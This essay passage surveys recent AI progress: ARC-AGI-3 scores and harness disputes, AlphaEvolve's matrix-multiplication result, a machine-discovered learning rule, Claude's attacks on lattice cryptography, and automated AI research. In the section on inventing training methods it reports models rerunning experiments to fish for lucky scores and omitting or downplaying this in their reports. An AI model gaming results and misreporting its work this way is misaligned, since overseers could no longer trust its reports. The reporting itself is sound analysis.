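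That does not mean the model had memorised the private tasks. But a developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful solutions, repeating this millions of times. After that much practice, a new private puzzle leaves the model little to learn, much as a new crossword does for someone who solves one every morning.

### Games without instructions

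The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. This is a sensible way to distinguish domains. They also checked that random moves would almost never solve a level, except for the easy opening ones.

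Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The number of actions people took then became the standard for AI systems. The score for a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number for the middle-ranked person among those who completed the level. If that person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, it gets 1%. A system that took 20 actions would get 25%. The squaring is there to penalise trial and error. In official tests, the Foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions, when completing the level would earn it only 4%.

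Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose the human number is 10 for every level, and a system takes 10, 20 and 40 actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 11%,

although it completed three levels out of five. The ratio h/a can go up to 1.15 on a single level, so unusual efficiency on one level can make up for a little waste on another.

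The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that some people completed each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%. The commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but its estimate is more plausible because many testers did not finish, and about half of those who did took more actions than the middle-ranked person.

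The score also doesn't count thinking, so a system can reason for an hour before each move without penalty. This makes it possible to compare people with machines, but the score measures only one type of efficiency.

### Below 1%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the models tested at the launch, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.40%, GPT-5.4 got 0.20% and Grok 4.20 got 0.10%. All of them used the Foundation's official set-up, which gave the model little more than the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

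Much simpler systems had done better in a trial competition the year before. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and explored those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The final test used different games, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but well-directed search evidently worked better than a language model at this stage.

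The next models were no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Foundation analysed 160 of their games to find out why. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the most common problem was that a model identified what individual actions did but could not combine these observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by the sixth that another poured paint. But it never inferred that it had to aim the container before pouring to copy the picture in the corner.

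The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Its training seems to have hindered it here. It knew many games and picked one that looked similar, which is a reasonable approach to most video games but a poor one when the designers have tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

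### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software that controls a model's input, memory and access to tools. The same model can get very different scores in different harnesses, so it matters who designed the harness and for what purpose.

Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search the record of its earlier moves. The designers of the early harnesses had access to only three public games, and the Duke harness solved all three about as efficiently as people do. The Foundation then tested it on other games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of a game called TR87, but it scored 0% with or without the harness on another game, BP35.

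The Foundation concluded that the model could evidently read the screen and press the right keys, so the format did not limit its performance. It also concluded that a harness made for familiar games did not help with unfamiliar ones, so the harness's score reflected its designers' intelligence. The evidence for this second conclusion is a little odd, because TR87 is not among the three games that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the designers had. The harness may have worked on one new game and failed on another, which would make it more general than the Foundation concluded, though still unreliable.

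The official leaderboard therefore excluded harnesses made for the test. A separate community leaderboard accepts them, and most of its scores are self-reported. By the end of July 2026, several harnesses had reached 99% or more on the public games. They often had a model write a program that predicted how the game would behave, then use that program to plan. People supplied this strategy, but it is very general, and the model had to fill in the details for each game.

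In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI found this puzzling, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Its researchers looked at the official harness and found two problems:

- The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time.
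- Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 42 screens.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

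In a response quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that people build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every user of the company's interface can turn them on. He admitted that different companies' settings might make comparisons less fair, but thought this tolerable as long as everyone reported the settings and the cost.

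This is a good rule for the purpose. A setting that keeps a model's earlier thoughts gives it no information about any game. A person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would also play badly, and letting them remember would not be cheating.

The Foundation now reports two scores. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes, while its Provider Adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

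Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. A fairer comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in two months. TNW also noticed that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

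The scores since the launch, with the harness for each, are as follows. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest Standard scores, from the Foundation's results of 4 December.

| Model | Month (2026) | Official or Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games, OpenAI's own test) |
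| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness is marked "probably" because the Foundation's list of results doesn't name the one used for Fable 5.2's higher score. Which model leads depends on the column. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100%, but Fable 5.2 does better when models have to rely on their own notes. The Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. This seems reasonable, though it tests a model's note-taking as much as its learning.

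### Notation and programs of Astra's own

Astra's notes in the Standard harness are probably the most interesting result, because neither the games' designers nor the prompt specified how to write them. It developed a shorthand for each game. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stood for the mechanisms' colours. Other notes listed which cell on the screen operated which control, or recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

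ARC Prize had seen other models do similar things, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. It describes them as an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. The notes list the objects and what each action changes, like the task environments that people wrote for the General Problem Solver, but Astra wrote its notes itself as it played.

The Foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from one of its outside partners that let the model run code. According to Strands Agents, which built on the same approach, the basic idea is to keep the history in an external log and fetch only the relevant parts. Astra wrote a different set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a route-finding program, maze_solver.py. It then added one program for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, and used a fourth to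 check its predictions against the screen.

The person who answered the sceptic in 2013 saw both choosing the problem and designing the algorithm as the human's job. In these games, people chose the problem, which was to win, but Astra found out what winning meant and wrote the search algorithm. The individual methods were not new, since route-finding is textbook material, but Astra recognised that it needed them and fitted them to rules it had discovered by playing.

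Astra was also efficient by the test's standard. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, even if the systems learned to finish the games. But it found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

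People are still far cheaper. The $18,817 run covered 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses. Most of the human testers' pay was for their time. The energy a brain uses during a game would cost about 0.07 cents if bought as electricity. Astra was more efficient than most of the human testers at learning from little experience, but far less efficient in its overall use of resources.

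### Practice for the test

A game can be new to a model even if the type of game is familiar. A developer could generate thousands of imitations of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, as seems to have happened with the earlier puzzles. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to correct for it, but it has no access to the companies' training data.

Chollet himself raised the possibility of targeting. A participant in a Hacker News discussion quoted him as saying that he had expected a frontier model to master the test in about a year, "though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". It took about six months, and he concluded that progress had been twice as fast as he expected. In the quoted remark, he did not accuse OpenAI of targeting the test.

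Scores from other companies fit the suspicion but do not prove it. In the Foundation's list, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored only slightly higher on the puzzles, at 83.9%, but reached 72.44% on the games. Practice with games would explain such a gap, but so would a general ability to keep track of a long task, which a model needs for hundreds of moves but not for a single picture. The two models may also have used different harnesses.

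There is some evidence of wider ability. According to OpenAI's article, GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the training data presumably included a great deal about the original.

Even if a company did train a model on imitations of the games, the model still had to discover the rules of the private ones. General practice at working out games is different from having the solutions built into a program, and most adults tested at the Foundation's centre had probably played video games before. Such practice would, however, undermine the inference from performance on these games to performance on other unfamiliar tasks. Testing that inference would require a type of task that no developer had anticipated.

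In April the Foundation had argued that AI models could reason well only in domains where they had enough knowledge and a way to check their answers during training, while human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's success makes that claim harder to defend, unless its training included many similar games. The Foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call Astra an AGI. It pointed out that its games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no chance events, unlike most situations people deal with.

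### ARC-AGI-4

Systems that run offline on limited hardware have also improved quickly. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 percentage points behind. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally, citing recent mathematical proofs as examples. ARC-AGI-3 does not really test invention, since its designers made sure members of the public could solve every game in about 20 minutes.

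## AI systems that construct algorithms

The sceptic of 2013 wanted to see an AI system construct algorithms across domains. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote solvers for games as it played them, but it built the solvers from textbook methods. Other AI systems have constructed new algorithms for multiplying matrices, sorting short lists, scheduling work in data centres, training game-playing programs and attacking encryption.

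The earliest systems could each construct only one type of algorithm. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, to play it. A year later DeepMind's AlphaDev did much the same for sorting. It built programs one processor instruction at a time and found a way to sort three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. Neither system meets the sceptic's standard, because people had to design a new game for each type of algorithm.

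### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A language model can write programs for almost anything, so it does not need a specially designed game. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions automatically. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, uses the same basic loop:

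1. Choose a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores, and have a language model suggest changes to the chosen program.
3. Run the changed program and have the evaluator score it.
4. Store the program with its score, and start again.

One problem that FunSearch worked on is a larger version of a problem from the card game Set. Each card in the game has four features, such as colour and shape, with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection of cards without a set can have at most 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and before FunSearch the largest known collection without a set had 496.

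DeepMind's researchers wrote a program that goes through the cards in order of priority and keeps each one unless it would complete a set. The language model wrote only the function that calculates each card's priority. If every card has the same priority and the program goes in numerical order, it keeps 2⁸ = 256 cards, the ones that never use the third value of any feature. FunSearch eventually produced a function that raised this to 512. The evaluator only checked for sets and counted the cards, and it contained no guidance on how to find large collections.

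Levin's universal search also generates programs and checks their results, but it tries every program in order of length. About 10^198 different texts are 100 printable characters long, so in practice the search would never reach a program of that length. A language model has learned from people's code which changes are sensible, so it can find a good program in far fewer attempts.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems:

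| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Attempts by the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

The last two rows suggest that AlphaEvolve relies much more on the language model's knowledge and much less on blind trial and error.

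Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve over 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, simplified a circuit in the company's AI chips, and sped up the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve uses. These tasks cover a wide range for a single system, although each had an answer that a computer could score.

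### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The standard method of multiplying two matrices computes each entry of the product by multiplying the numbers in a row of the first by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adding the results. The product of two 4 × 4 matrices has 16 entries, and each takes four multiplications, for a total of 64. For 2 × 2 matrices, the total is eight.

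In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The numbers on the right are for an example in which the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Strassen's products | Example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = (a + d)(e + h) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
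| m₂ = (c + d)e | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ = a(f − h) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ = d(g − e) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ = (a + b)h | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ = (c − a)(e + f) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ = (b − d)(g + h) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

The top row of the answer is m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19 and m₃ + m₅ = 22. The bottom row is m₂ + m₄ = 43 and m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 50. The school method gives the same four numbers.

Strassen's formulas still work if the letters stand for blocks of numbers. One can therefore multiply two 4 × 4 matrices by cutting each into four 2 × 2 blocks. This takes seven block multiplications, each of which takes seven ordinary ones, for a total of 49. The nesting can continue for larger matrices, and the savings grow with size (Quanta Magazine, 2022). The extra additions matter less, because adding two large blocks is much quicker than multiplying them.

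AlphaEvolve reduced the total to 48 multiplications by writing a search program that found the new method. It started from a standard numerical technique that begins with random coefficients and adjusts them until the multiplication comes out right. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve's additions included random noise to help the technique explore and a penalty that pushes the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The same approach improved the best known totals for 13 other sizes of matrix, but only matched the known total of 23 for 3 × 3 matrices.

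Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in its setting after 56 years. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Shmuel Winograd had published a trick in 1968 that also needs only 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

This uses three multiplications in place of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on the row and y₁y₂ only on the column, so each can be calculated once and reused. The 16 entries then take two multiplications each, as do the four rows and four columns, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. However, the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrix blocks, so Winograd's trick cannot be nested as Strassen's can. A footnote in the AlphaEvolve paper mentions methods with this limitation. AlphaEvolve's result is therefore new, but narrower than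 many people would gather from the headline.

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Everywhere |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | Numbers, but not blocks |
| Strassen, 1969, nested | 49 | Everywhere |
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 47 | Only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | Numbers and blocks, using complex numbers |

People soon improved on AlphaEvolve's method, which needed complex numbers. These involve the square root of −1 and take more work to multiply. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, by Dumas and two colleagues (June 2025), gives a version that uses only ordinary fractions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives another version, which loses less accuracy to rounding.

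The practical gain is small. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of nesting take about 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 13.8 billion. But additions also take time. The most efficient version in a University of Lille catalogue takes about 7.4 × n^2.79 operations in total for n × n matrices, while a common variant of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.81. If one ignores smaller terms, the new method needs fewer operations only when n is above roughly a million.

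As of August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* listed finding a general method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem. It warned that somebody might find one by using more computing power, without any mathematical insight.

### What people supplied

DeepMind's researchers sum up the division of labour as the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". For the 4 × 4 result, people supplied the following:

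- the problem, in a mathematical form that researchers had used since Strassen's work
- the starting code, with a standard optimiser and a measure of error
- an evaluator, which ran each search program several times and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them
- a request in plain English for coefficients close to whole or half numbers

Google DeepMind (2025) calls the starting code a minimal skeleton, and for most problems it could be very crude. For some matrix sizes, though, the researchers got better results by adding ideas of their own. The best form for a solution also varied. The researchers suspect that it helps to evolve a program that constructs the answer directly when the answer is very symmetric, and a program that searches for the answer in other cases. This choice resembles the choice of representation that the General Problem Solver could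 not make for itself.

Other users of AlphaEvolve have supplied the same kinds of input. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to software that calculates with encrypted data, and a programmer first has to provide expert instructions, an example program and an evaluator. The loop is no longer exclusive to DeepMind. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

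An evaluator can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that the experts spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered a missing constraint only when they saw early results. For example, if an evaluator rewards short delivery routes but doesn't require the van to visit every town, the best-scoring program will return a route of zero length.

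People still supply much that is specific to each task, but a way to recognise a solution is much less than Deep Blue's designers had to provide. Anyone can check whether 512 cards contain a set, but the check gives little idea of how to find 512 cards that don't. When AlphaEvolve has an evaluator, the language model and the search supply most of the method. Its designers acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside its scope.

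### A discovered learning rule

AlphaZero and MuZero learned how to play using learning rules that people had designed. Such a rule determines how a network's weights change after a win, a loss or a reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) describes a learning rule that was found by a machine.

The method has two levels. At the lower level, many agents play games. Each agent is a network that chooses moves and makes extra predictions with no predefined meaning. At the upper level, another network takes as input what an agent did and what rewards followed, and sets targets for the agent's choices and predictions. The agent changes its weights to get closer to these targets, so the upper network is the learning rule. Training adjusts the upper network's weights so that agents following the rule collect more reward.

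The researchers found a rule called Disco57 in this way, using 57 Atari games. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), it scored 13.86 on those games, better than any rule designed by people. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score.

The search had used those same games, so the results on other games are more important. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen, a group of games with randomly generated levels, on the survival game Crafter, and on NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game. The agents learned each new game from scratch, using the same learning rule. A second rule, Disco103, came from a more varied collection of games and performed better.

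Some of the extra predictions turned out to be about useful things that nobody had programmed the agents to predict, such as an upcoming large reward or a change in how varied an agent's own choices would be.

Oh and colleagues still chose the games, the network design and the general form of the rule, but within those limits a machine produced a learning rule that works on games it was not made for. AlphaZero's learning rule was the main reason for describing it as a general human-made algorithm, and Disco57 shows that people do not have to write such a rule themselves.

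### General-purpose models and encryption

AlphaEvolve and Disco57 came from systems built to search for algorithms. Ordinary language models can now do similar work when they run as agents. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a single key. The other was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system meant to resist quantum computers.

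The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model developed and verified the HAWK attack in about 60 hours, in a set-up with several agents. Anthropic's estimates of the work needed to break HAWK fell as follows:

| Version of HAWK | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

At a billion steps a second, 2^64 steps take nearly 600 years and 2^38 take less than five minutes. Breaking the two larger versions is still far from feasible. The attack is a better algorithm, but it still takes exponential time, and it does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

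On 30 November Anthropic published a broader result by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points that can be described by the steps leading from point to point. For example, the steps (7, 10) and (12, 17) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. Taking (12, 17) ten times forwards and (7, 10) seventeen times backwards gives the short step (1, 0), which is hard to spot from the original two. In hundreds of dimensions, finding short steps is so hard that cryptographers use the problem to protect keys. Many systems use structured lattices, which have an extra pattern that keeps the keys small.

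The new algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. For example, the quasi-polynomial function n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30 when n = 1,024, compared with about 10^9 for n³ and 10^308 for 2^n.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its initial assessment that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to such systems. The US standards agency, NIST, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic released three other papers at the same time, and The Record reported that these support the security of some kinds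 of lattice system.

Here a general-purpose model constructed a new algorithm in a field where experts had looked hard for one. As in AlphaEvolve's tasks, a computer could check the work. It can test whether an attack on HAWK-256 recovers the key, and it can check the proofs in the November papers because they are written in Lean.

### Inventing training methods

AI systems have so far been less successful at inventing new ways to train language models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

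On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time and left out the parts that broke the task's limits. Even this gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their results. When they were not making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted its own reruns.

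Newer models, which probably had SDPO in their training data, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. The idea was already available to these models, so part of their difficulty must have been in implementing it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much more favourable result. In this study, AI agents invented training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round safety rules. Five agents at a time, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, tested each with about half an hour of training on one processor,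 and shared the results.

Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the evaluator measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean. Fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 give (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 0.25. If any fraction is zero, the combined score is zero, so an agent cannot get a high score by doing well on only one test. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

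For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by chance, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. Chance does not fully explain the agents' result, however, because the top method for each failure also improved on the original model in a test that the agents never saw.

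Most of the agents' methods were also fairly conventional. For flattery, 98% of them were of one known type, in which the model trains on better answers it has written itself. The agents were good at choosing, combining and adjusting existing techniques.

### Does a clear score explain the difference?

Agents seem to need a clear score. In a July 2026 study, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 1 and 2 out of 6. The agents easily set up hundreds of experiments but were poor at deciding which were worth running and when to abandon an approach. Each spent less than half its budget. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by researchers who worked on the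 study, contrasts this with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

A score is not sufficient, however, because Epoch AI's task had one too. Other differences between that test and the alignment study probably matter as much:

| | Epoch AI's test | Alignment study |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents had to produce | A new technique | Any method within the rules |
| Human work for comparison | A finished, successful paper | Untested ideas from up to eight hours' work |
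| Computing time | 3,000 processor-hours for each model | About 75 processor-hours of training for 150 attempts |

The human work used in each comparison explains much of the gap. Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had succeeded, and most ideas for training methods do not. Chen and colleagues used the researchers' ideas without selecting among them, but picked the agents' best. The first comparison therefore favors people and the second favors agents. A fairer test would give both the same time, equipment and chances to revise.

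The speed and quality of feedback may also matter. The agents in the alignment study could find out within an hour whether a change had worked, and the evaluator rewarded small improvements. Search works well under these conditions, as it does in AlphaEvolve. It works less well if each test is slow and noisy, or if a good idea shows no benefit until all its parts are in place. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the shape of the problem as one possible reason why AI makes more discoveries in some fields than in others. It also lists two others: developers may spend more on training for some fields, and companies may keep discoveries about AI secret.

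In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people made the deep contributions, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. One was Muon, a new optimiser that cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 in October 2024. AI systems had a part in four recent improvements. The contest is not a fair test of current models, because no AI agent of 2024 could have competed seriously and later entrants had fewer easy improvements left to find. But it does suggest that, even with a clear score to improve, there is plenty of room for ideas that incremental changes do not produce.

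At OpenAI, agents do much of the work supporting such ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they could name. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex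 suggested a change.

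## Proving theorems across mathematics

Language models have probably read the proofs of the six theorems that the sceptic of 2013 listed, so unsolved problems make a fairer test. Even then, someone has to check that a problem is really open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* that the model had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

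### Systems built for mathematics

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, combines a deduction engine with a small language model. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules to a diagram until nothing new follows. If that does not prove the theorem, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine runs again.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. The engine cannot find a proof, so the language model adds a point D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

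The language model learned which points to add without any human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. When a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This process produced about 100 million theorems and proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a contest for the best high school students. The previous best program had solved ten, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

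AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced six months later, covers much more of mathematics. It treats a proof as a game in which each move is a step in the proof-checking language Lean, and the program wins when it has nothing left to prove. A neural network and a tree search like AlphaZero's choose the moves. AlphaProof trained on some 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. Many translations were wrong, but the program could still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. For hard problems, it also made up variants and trained on those.

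Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad and missed a gold medal by one point. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. People had built the rules of geometry, the connection to Lean and the training method into the systems. They also translated the contest problems into formal language by hand.

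### General-purpose models

A year later, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025) contrasts OpenAI's entry, a general-purpose language model, with AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind built for a single branch of mathematics.

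| | DeepMind's two systems, 2024 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Points out of 42 | 28 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand | Original wording |
| Form of the proofs | Formal | Ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days for one problem | Two sessions of four and a half hours |

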